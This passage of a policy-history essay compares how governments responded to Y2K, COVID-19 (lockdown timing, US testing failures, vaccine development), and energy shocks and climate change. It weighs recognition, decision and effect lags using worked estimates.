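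It is less clear how little Italy spent. The Cooperation Center compared countries' 1999 spending per telephone line, to adjust roughly for their dependence on computers. The figures were about $195 for the United States and $97 for Italy, but they leave out earlier years, when Americans did much of their work. IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States comes to nearly $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the gap was closer to eight to one, which would support Quiggin.

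Italy also benefited from work that others had paid for. Software suppliers corrected their products for customers everywhere, and late starters could use cheap tools and published lists of faulty equipment. Motorola paid overtime to support radio and paging networks in Italy over the New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Quiggin replies that, in that case, Australia should have waited too. That may be right for Australia alone, but if every country had waited, late starters would have had no tools to use.

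Another explanation is that countries that spent little depended less on computers. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced users should have had more trouble, because they relied on older systems.

The evidence from small firms supports Quiggin better. The American president's council conceded in its final report that most faults could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. The Senate committee lists malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of French small businesses and at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which had prepared more. Most firms in both countries evidently coped. The lower British figure is only a hint that preparation reduced failures, because the committee couldn't verify every report and the two groups of firms differ.

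Large organisations could not so easily wait for programs to fail before fixing them. If a company's programmers can repair two programs a day and one breaks each week, they can fix it the same day. If 40 break at once, repairing them all takes 20 days, and payroll may be among them. Quiggin answers that failures would have been spread out, because financial systems process future dates and many organisations began their 2000 accounting year during 1999. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to come in 1999, yet Quiggin notes that no critical system was reported to have failed that year. This is a fair argument against much of the spending in late 1999, but a weaker one against earlier repairs, which may be why 1999 was quiet.

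Tests provide more direct evidence, because engineers could set a system's clock forward and watch what happened. In one test, a Swedish nuclear reactor's computers shut it down. Chrysler found that nobody could get into or out of one of its car plants. British officials discovered that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. The faults were real, but the tests don't show how much damage they would have done, since staff might have found a way round them in an hour.

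Tests also showed that some fears were exaggerated. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment to fail, but by the end of the year test results suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent.

The evidence therefore supports repairing the large financial and administrative systems, which used dates constantly and had many organisations depending on them. Much of the checking of lifts, machinery and small firms' computers was probably unnecessary, although nobody could have known that about the machinery without testing much of it.

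### How to judge a disaster that did not happen

When prevention works, the most obvious evidence that it was needed never appears. Suppose someone thinks the bug was equally likely to be a serious danger or a trivial one. Suppose also that a quiet New Year was certain if the danger was trivial, and 90 per cent likely if it was serious but repairs were thorough. After thorough repairs and a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was serious falls only from 50 to 47 per cent, so the quiet is very weak evidence that the danger was trivial.

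Calm in places that made no repairs is much more informative. If a serious bug would have left them only a 20 per cent chance of a quiet New Year, then a quiet New Year there reduces the probability that the bug was serious to 17 per cent. This is why the argument depends so heavily on how unprepared Italy really was.

At Asilomar, biologists could relax their precautions in stages and see whether any harm followed. The millennium came only once, so the best substitute would have been to leave copies of some systems unrepaired, run them past midnight, and record what broke and how long it took to fix. Governments showed little interest in finding out. Australia officially estimated its national spending on the problem at A$12 billion, but its published 17-page account of the programme did not compare costs and benefits. Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, that hardly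 anyone on either side of the debate has changed their mind.

Such doubts also affect how people treat those who prevent disasters. Koskinen said in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that he could have been a hero only if half the world had stopped and he had got it going again. Voters also tend to reward disaster relief more than prevention.

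## COVID-19: fast vaccines after a slow start

A new coronavirus began spreading in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019 and caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed at least seven million people. The pandemic is a good test of how governments respond to a danger that grows exponentially, although the danger was a virus rather than a technology. Steering technology in this case meant speeding it up, above all tests and vaccines. Most Western governments took ten weeks or more to act firmly on the first reports, which was far too slow for this virus. Vaccines then arrived in less than a year.

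### The first reports and the first strong measures

Doctors in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) picked up the reports on 31 December. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome online on 11 January 2020, so laboratories anywhere could design tests and vaccines without a sample. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January but did not declare an international emergency until eight days later, as Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) recounts.

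That declaration was the highest level of alert WHO could issue, but most governments did little about it. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

| Place | Early strong measure | Date in 2020 | Days after the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Epidemic command centre | 20 January | 20 |
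| China | Lockdown of Wuhan | 23 January | 23 |
| South Korea | Approval of a commercial test | 4 February | 35 |
| Italy | National lockdown | 9 March | 69 |
| United States | National emergency | 13 March | 73 |
| United Kingdom | Advice to avoid contact, then lockdown | 16 and 23 March | 76 and 83 |

The United States barred most foreign travellers from China in early February, but the virus was already in the country and also arrived from other countries.

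Taiwan acted even faster at its airports, where officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* reports that Taiwan introduced its first border measure, a category that evidently includes such checks, one day after the first reported case, while 49 other places took an average of about 50 days. The virus didn't reach Taiwan unusually early. Taiwan confirmed its first case on 21 January, the same day as the United States, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*.

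Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, in 2003. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* credits that experience with improving Taiwan's disease control and making its public more alert. South Korea had a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, then changed its law so regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Both places had decided much of their response in advance, which is the advantage Friedman saw in automatic rules.

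The size of the outbreak when a government acts matters more than the date. New Zealand began its lockdown on 25 March, two days after Britain. Britain had already recorded more than 300 deaths from COVID-19, but New Zealand had recorded none, and it eliminated the virus for a time.

### What a week was worth

If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of three days, a one-week delay multiplies cases by five and a two-week delay by about 25. Some outbreaks grew faster. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates that early in Germany's outbreak, each infected person infected others at a rate of 0.41 a day and recovered at a rate of 0.12. The difference, 0.29, implies a doubling time of 2.4 days, so a two-week delay would multiply cases by nearly 60.

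People tend to underestimate exponential growth, but even officials who understood it were looking at old information. Suppose 1 per cent of infected people die, typically about three weeks after they catch the virus. One death implies about 100 infections three weeks earlier. If infections have doubled every three days since then, there are now nearly 13,000. The real number is probably lower, because the first deaths tend to come from the shortest illnesses, but a country recording its first death, as England did on 5 March, can still have thousands of infections.

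Widespread testing would have given earlier notice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that ministers did not know how far the virus had spread because testing was limited. By 13 March it was clear there were several times more cases than they had thought. If that date marks recognition in Britain, the recognition lag was 73 days, and the decision lag was three days to the voluntary measures and ten to the lockdown.

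In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated what faster action would have achieved in England. They modelled how people of different ages in seven regions caught the virus, went into hospital, recovered or died, with care homes represented separately. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital patients, test results and antibodies in donated blood, then reran the first wave with different lockdown dates.

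In the model, 48,600 people died by 1 July 2020. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. These changes are smaller than the fivefold change that a week of doubling every three days would produce, probably in part because people had already begun to keep apart before the lockdown.

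The model left out individual households and did not separately represent infections caught in hospital. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

The Inquiry relied on this model when it concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected that the Inquiry's summary presented an estimate as established fact. The letter also pointed out that the model had brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the compulsory lockdown. The Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that the wording was too definite but kept the finding that the lockdown came a week late.

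In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) used daily deaths to estimate when people had caught the virus, and found that new infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown on 23 March. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun gave a similar result. Wood and colleagues conclude that the lockdown sped up the decline but was probably not needed to start it. If so, an earlier compulsory order would have saved fewer lives than the Inquiry's summary implied, but voluntary measures a week earlier could still have saved a great many.

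Wood and colleagues also object that the models ignored the costs of the restrictions. They estimate that the measures saved at most 300,000 lives, with ten years left in each, and cost £1 trillion. That is over £330,000 per year of life, more than ten times what Britain's health service normally pays for a drug that adds a year of life. This calculation attributes the whole economic loss to the restrictions, although they accept that some of it would have happened under any response. But even if the figure is roughly right, expensive lockdowns are a reason to act early. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* finds that acting a week sooner could have cut the time England needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

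By the autumn of 2020 every government understood the danger, but several still acted late. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not begin a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In England, ministers tried weak restrictions despite warnings, then ordered a second lockdown from 5 November. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The delays in England and Wales do not fit well with Schubert's view that people respond vigorously once they see a disaster coming, because ministers saw the second wave coming and had been through the first six months earlier.

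### How the United States failed to test

The United States had some of the world's best laboratories, and the standard method of detecting a virus's genes was decades old. German scientists published a working test by mid-January. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) chose to develop its own, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised on 4 February. South Korea approved its first commercial test the same day.

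The CDC sent kits to state laboratories that week. Within days, many found that one part of the kit gave a positive signal even for samples without the virus, so they couldn't trust the results. The CDC later traced the false signals to contamination and a flaw in the test's design. While it looked for a solution, most states had to send their samples to the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta.

University and hospital laboratories could have filled the gap, but the rules prevented them. In normal times they could design and use their own tests without asking the FDA. Once the health secretary declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's authorisation, so the declaration meant to speed things up made testing harder. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed an application for his laboratory's test and then learned he also had to send it by post.

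Until late February, the CDC also generally limited tests to people who had been to China or had been in contact with a known case. Doctors were therefore unlikely to find people who had caught the virus locally, and the lack of confirmed local cases made it look as though the virus wasn't spreading.

On 26 February the FDA agreed that state laboratories could use the kit without the faulty part. Three days later it let qualified laboratories use their own tests while they waited for approval. By 6 March South Korea had tested well over 100,000 people, while journalists at *The Atlantic* could confirm fewer than 2,000 tests in the United States. Testing stayed limited across the country until the end of April, according to *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*.

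The FDA had a reason to be careful, because a bad test can send infected people back to work. When it allowed companies to sell antibody tests without authorisation in March, many poor ones reached the market, and it tightened the rules again in May. But the February policy made the whole country depend on one kit. The Manhattan Project's leaders had paid for several methods at once because they expected some to fail. In the case of COVID-19 testing, several laboratories were willing to supply alternative tests themselves.

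Working test kits might not have spared the United States a large epidemic, since Britain had a working test in January and still made too few. But Americans would at least have known in mid-February how far the virus had spread.

### How vaccines came within a year

A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, according to *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett's summary of the UK Inquiry's findings on vaccines and treatments. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome was published.

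The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions that cells use to make proteins. The vaccine's mRNA tells cells to make the spike protein on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system then learns to recognise the spike. To target a new virus, a company changes the mRNA sequence and can keep most of its manufacturing process. The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a design two days after seeing the genome, and they gave their first volunteer a dose on 16 March.

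Vaccine developers could work quickly because others had already solved the hard problems. Research on SARS and MERS had identified the spike protein as the best target, and by 2017 scientists knew how to hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown that changing one of mRNA's building blocks stops it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers had developed tiny particles of fat to carry mRNA into cells. Much of the research on mRNA vaccines was aimed at cancer, as Hallett notes.

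Companies usually test a vaccine in three phases. They check its safety in dozens of people, look for the right dose in hundreds, and then compare it with a placebo in tens of thousands. They usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next. In 2020 they overlapped the phases, and regulators examined data as it arrived. The overlap mainly put money at risk, because regulators still required results from the large final trial.

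Pfizer's vaccine trial was quick because the pandemic was infecting volunteers at a high rate. The trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received the vaccine and half a placebo. When 170 participants had fallen ill, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95 per cent. If the disease had been rare, it might have taken years to reach 170 cases.

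### Operation Warp Speed

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to around $18 billion by the end of 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, ran the program with General Gustave Perna, an army logistics expert.

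The programme backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, so that one technology could fail without ruining the plan. It also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Suppose making doses early costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, in which case the doses are thrown away. The expected waste is $500 million. If early production prevents 10,000 deaths when the vaccine works, it prevents 5,000 on average, so the expected waste is $100,000 per death prevented. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost far more per life saved.

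The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. It authorised Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021, but Novavax's not until July 2022. The other two never received American authorisation. Americans had received more than 300 million doses by June 2021.

Delivery started badly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. Warp Speed had concentrated on making vaccines and shipping them to the states, which had too little money and too few staff to run mass vaccination at short notice.

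| | Already in place | Added because of the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Research on spikes, mRNA and fat particles | The genome, and designs within days |
| **Testing** | Trial networks and the three-phase method | Overlapping phases and faster reviews |
| **Manufacturing** | Some factories and skilled staff | Production before approval |
| **Sales** | Ordinary vaccine markets | Huge orders placed in advance |

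Warp Speed was not responsible for the results in the first column, and was at most partly responsible for those in the second. Pfizer turned down American government money for development, though it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine was authorised. BioNTech had support from the German government. Moderna depended much more on the American government because it had never brought a product to market. The programme probably did more to increase the supply of doses in early 2021 than to bring forward the first one. The extra supply was valuable because COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day that January.

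Britain's own vaccine taskforce also backed several candidates. Hallett cites an estimate that vaccination had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. She also credits a British trial of existing drugs in hospital patients, which showed that dexamethasone, a cheap anti-inflammatory, prevented deaths. The drug had saved an estimated one million lives worldwide by March 2021.

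The vaccine was developed in record time but still came too late for many people. The American death toll passed 300,000 on 14 December 2020, the day the first Americans were vaccinated outside trials.

### What lasted

The Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 doesn't bind any country yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the benefits that come from studying them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains.

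Richer countries want quick access to virus samples and genetic data, while poorer countries want enforceable contracts that guarantee them a share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Poorer countries have good reason to insist on this, because rich governments bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines in advance, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. But rich countries also reasonably argue that slow sharing of samples and data would delay vaccines for everyone.

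The annual assembly of May 2026 ended without a deal, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, even though WHO was responding to a new Ebola outbreak. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. A deal then would come more than seven years after the emergency declaration, which is even slower than the American rules on gain-of-function research. Governments did finish one smaller reform. Since September 2025, WHO has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one many governments ignored in 2020.

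The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of rich democracies backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the next pandemic threat. Its supporters want scientists to develop prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses in advance, much as research on SARS and MERS helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines. The goal is voluntary.

Even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days, tests and early restrictions would have to slow the spread until then. No real epidemic would keep doubling every three days for that long, but if one did, 33 doublings would turn a single infection into more than eight billion.

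The United States has since cut back its support for mRNA, the quickest vaccine technology in 2020. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. That August HHS said it was ending 22 more mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not cut other uses of mRNA. During the pandemic, Donald Trump had called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025).

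The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He preferred "whole-virus vaccines" and other methods that he said keep working as viruses mutate. Rosen reports in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* that scientists say the government's reasons are factually wrong. Kennedy is right that protection against catching COVID-19 faded and that new variants weakened it. But protection against severe illness declined much less, and flu vaccines made from whole viruses need regular updating too. In a new pandemic, the months that mRNA vaccines save could matter more than how long their protection lasts.

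Other American preparations have also shrunk. Erin Abramsohn, a former CDC official, estimates in Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* that the federal government has withdrawn $11.4 billion of pandemic money from states and localities since the start of 2025, and has cancelled or suspended another $2.3 billion in research grants. Truthout campaigns against the administration, and the $11.4 billion overstates the loss of lasting capacity because some of it was left over from the COVID-19 emergency. But CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported in July 2026 that the government's own health agencies say they need a large increase in funding to prepare for future emergencies.

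## Energy: quick responses to supply shocks, slow ones to climate change

Governments can act within months when oil or gas suddenly becomes scarce, but they have responded much more slowly to climate change. France committed to nuclear power five months after the oil shock of 1973 began, and Germany opened its first terminal for shipped gas less than ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Between 1988 and 1992, governments accepted that burning fossil fuels was warming the climate, but the world's emissions have still not begun a lasting fall.

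### France turns to nuclear power

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to some countries that supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled by January. France was not embargoed but still had to pay the higher price, and imported oil met 70 per cent of its energy needs, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal to fall back on.

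In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large programme of nuclear construction. *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans*, a history by the state utility EDF, describes the initial plan as 13 nuclear plants in two years. EDF ordered 16 reactors in 1974, which Works in Progress says doubled its order book.

A small group of ministers, officials and engineers made the decision, and Parliament did not vote on it. PEON, an advisory commission with members from the civil service, EDF and manufacturers, had been pressing for more reactors before the oil shock. Course slides from CERES, a teaching centre at the École normale supérieure in Paris, date France's choice of the light-water reactor, an American type cooled by ordinary water, to 1969. So when the oil shock came, France already had a design, a buyer and a nuclear industry, much as vaccine developers already had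 mRNA technology in 2020.

EDF then built its reactors in series to standard designs. The 16 reactors of 1974 produced about 900 megawatts each, and later series were larger. Standardisation let suppliers make parts in batches, safety officials review a design once for many sites, and experienced crews move from one site to the next. EDF managed the construction itself and bought its reactors from a single company, while American utilities ordered a variety of designs from several. EDF could also borrow heavily abroad because the state backed its debts, as the Paris School of Economics' *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?* explains.

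EDF built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, nearly four a year. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 per cent in 1973 to 24 per cent in 1980, 65 per cent in 1985 and 75 per cent in 1990. The share was 77 per cent in 2014, according to grid-operator figures in Midtown Blogger's *Nuclear Power in France* (2015).

The first reactors ordered under the plan began supplying power in 1980, so the decision lag was a few months and the effect lag about six years. The reactors came too late to help with the 1973 shock, but they helped after the Iranian revolution of 1979 pushed oil prices up again. The plan also dealt with only part of the problem, because nuclear power could replace oil in power stations and some home heating, but not in cars.

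### What France gave up for speed

EDF left the risks of nuclear power and the management of radioactive waste out of its calculations, according to the Paris School of Economics. Discussion of the environment within government was mostly about whether the plants might warm the rivers. Opponents outside government had few ways to influence the plan, and many protested in the streets. In 1977 a protester died when police broke up a demonstration against a reactor at Creys-Malville.

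The planners also badly overestimated how much electricity France would need. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical account by a French energy group, calls the forecasts behind the decisions of 1973 and 1974 unrealistic. Planners commonly expected electricity use to double every ten years, which would have multiplied it more than sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but French consumption grew about two and a half times. According to the CERES slides, the original aim was about 170 plants by 2000, roughly three times as many reactors as France ended up with. Even the smaller fleet left EDF with surplus power, much of which it exported.

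More public debate about France's 1974 nuclear plan might have exposed its weak forecasts, but would also have delayed the reactors. On balance the plan achieved its aims, and France now has unusually low emissions for a rich industrial country, although hardly anyone in 1974 was thinking about the climate.

Repeating one design also means that one fault can affect many plants. In 2022 EDF shut about a dozen reactors to deal with corrosion in their pipes, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over 40 years. By then France had also lost much of its ability to build quickly. The reactor begun at Flamanville in 2007 did not supply the grid until December 2024. *A New Nuclear Plan for France?*, by Mangeon and Roger, compares the Messmer plan with the programme of new reactors that President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2022.

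### Germany replaces Russian gas

Germany had several warnings about the risk of depending on Russian gas. Russia cut off supplies to Ukraine in January 2006 and again in 2009, when parts of south-eastern Europe lost their gas for about two weeks. German companies still joined a project for a second pipeline under the Baltic Sea after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By 2021 Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports. Successive governments regarded Russian gas as cheap and reliable, and thought that Russia needed the income too much to stop selling.

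Germany saw the need to act when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the country would build terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Germany had none, partly because the energy company Uniper had recently shelved a planned terminal at the port of Wilhelmshaven for lack of customers.

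In May the German parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act. It declared the listed terminals and their pipelines urgently necessary, let authorities skip environmental impact assessments for some of them, shortened the time for public objections and sent legal challenges straight to the Federal Administrative Court. The Wilhelmshaven terminal opened on 17 December, 293 days after Scholz's announcement. A terminal on land usually takes several years to build. Germany saved time by hiring a ship that could turn the liquefied gas back into gas, so workers had to build only a jetty and a pipeline.

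If the 2006 cut-off counts as the first warning, the recognition lag was 16 years. The decision lag was about three months and the effect lag about seven months. This fits Schubert's view that people respond vigorously once they see a danger, but it also shows that this tendency helps little before then, since Germany let its dependence grow for most of those 16 years.

The terminal came too late to add much to the gas supply that year. Russia had stopped deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Germany got through the winter mainly by importing more gas from Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, filling its storage sites and using less. Its gas consumption in 2022 was about 14 per cent below the average of the previous four years, partly because the weather was mild.

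Germany's quick response was expensive. The estimated cost of floating terminals rose within months from about €3 billion to over €6 billion, and the government set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices. Environmental groups objected to the skipped assessments and to the chlorine that the Wilhelmshaven ship released into the sea. The terminals could also outlast the emergency by two decades, because the law allows them to handle LNG until the end of 2043, only about a year before Germany is supposed to reach net zero emissions in 2045.

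### Climate change from the first warnings to Paris

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal could warm the Earth. A scientific panel warned President Lyndon Johnson about this warming in 1965. The best date for a well-founded warning is probably 1979, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Its central estimate of about 3°C is close to the modern one.

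Politicians began to recognise climate change as a problem in 1988. In June the NASA scientist James Hansen told American senators that he was 99 per cent sure the warming was not a natural variation. Later that year governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the science, and Margaret Thatcher warned that humanity might have begun a massive experiment with the planet. In 1992 more than 150 countries signed a UN convention that aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions.

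Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits, the United States never ratified the treaty, and it took effect only in 2005. Much of the early reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry rather than from climate policy. Russia's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels fell by 31 per cent during the 1990s, according to the *2025 report* of EDGAR, the EU's emissions database.

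An attempt at a broader treaty failed in Copenhagen in 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each government chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it. Those terms brought in nearly every country but left the combined targets far short of what the goal required.

| Fossil CO2 emissions, billion tonnes | 1990 | 2015 | 2024 |
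|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | 22.7 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| **China** | 2.4 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| **United States** | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| **India** | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| **European Union** | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

According to these figures, also from EDGAR, the world's emissions have risen by about 75 per cent since 1990. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, including those from clearing forests, at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. Over the previous decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

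UNEP estimated in October 2026 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that warming would continue after that, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. If countries kept their pledges and continued with similar efforts, warming would be 2.6°C. If they also met their net-zero targets, it would be about 2.1°C. UNEP also concluded that the world will unavoidably exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree.

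| | Warning | Recognition | Decision | Measurable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French dependence on oil** | October 1973 | Winter of 1973–74 | March 1974 | 1980 |
| **German dependence on Russian gas** | January 2006 | February 2022 | May 2022 | December 2022 |
| **Climate change** | 1979 | 1988–92 | 1997 | Slower growth in emissions after about 2015, but no lasting fall by 2026 |

### Why recognition was not enough

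A government that cuts emissions pays now, and most of the benefit comes decades later. Economists compare the two by discounting, which gives future benefits less weight. At 5 per cent a year, preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth 76 cents today. At 1.4 per cent, the rate the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2006, it is worth about $25. Elections make the problem worse, since a minister who raises fuel prices will probably leave office long before anyone can detect the effect on the climate. The French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel taxes in 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests.

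Most of the benefit of cutting emissions also goes to other countries. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers 5 per cent of it. That country gains only $10 from each tonne it cuts, so it has no selfish reason to spend $50 on cutting one, even though the world would be $150 better off. The Montreal Protocol was easier because the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. The number of emitters explains only part of the difficulty with CO2. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports that six economies, counting the European Union as one, produce 62 per cent of emissions. Six governments could in principle negotiate among themselves, but they would still disagree about who should pay.

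Oil, coal and car companies had a lot to lose from climate action, and in 1989 they formed the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that Exxon's own scientists had forecast warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised doubt. President Trump has called climate change a hoax and withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement. The withdrawal helped make UNEP's latest outlook worse than the previous year's, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*.

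Equipment lasts a long time too. Suppose everything that burns fossil fuel lasts 30 years, the ages are evenly spread, and from today people replace each worn-out item with a clean one. Emissions would fall steadily to zero over 30 years, but they would still total about 570 billion tonnes, equal to 15 years at today's rate. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. Staying within that limit would mean scrapping power stations and furnaces that still work. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, and every coal plant built after 1992 added to it.

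Cutting emissions also takes a long time to show results because warming depends mainly on the total CO2 people have emitted. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and 0.1°C of warming. The temperature therefore keeps rising even if emissions stay level, and warming largely stops only when net emissions reach zero.

A new supply shock in 2026 did little for the climate. War with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Carbon Brief projects that oil emissions will fall by 1.9 per cent in 2026, but total CO2 emissions are still set to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes because of fires and forest damage in south-east Asia. High prices temporarily reduce oil use, but they also make coal more attractive, as they did in Germany in 2022.

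### Making the alternative cheap

The most successful climate policy so far has been to make clean energy cheaper. Japan began subsidising rooftop solar panels in the 1990s, and in 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. The price started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the market price, and electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. This demand gave manufacturers a reason to build large factories, and Chinese companies, helped by cheap credit and local government support, then expanded production enormously.

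Manufacturing costs often fall by a fairly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction *r*, then after *n* doublings

***c* = *c*₀ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ**

where *c*₀ is the starting cost. For solar panels, *r* has averaged roughly 20 per cent since the 1970s. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in total production, would therefore cut the cost by 89 per cent. The equation can't prove that subsidies caused the fall, because cheaper panels also attract more buyers. But few people would have bought panels at the prices of 2000 without help, so the subsidies probably brought the fall forward by many years. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023.

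Reactors followed a different path. France's Court of Auditors (2012) found that building costs per megawatt roughly doubled in real terms between Fessenheim, the first plant of the standard fleet, and Chooz, one of the last. Nuclear power has all the warning signs of entrenchment that Collingridge listed. Solar panels, by contrast, are small and quick to install, so manufacturers can make millions, learn from their mistakes and change the design within a year or two. Large amounts of solar power need stronger grids and storage for the night, but people can also add batteries in small steps.

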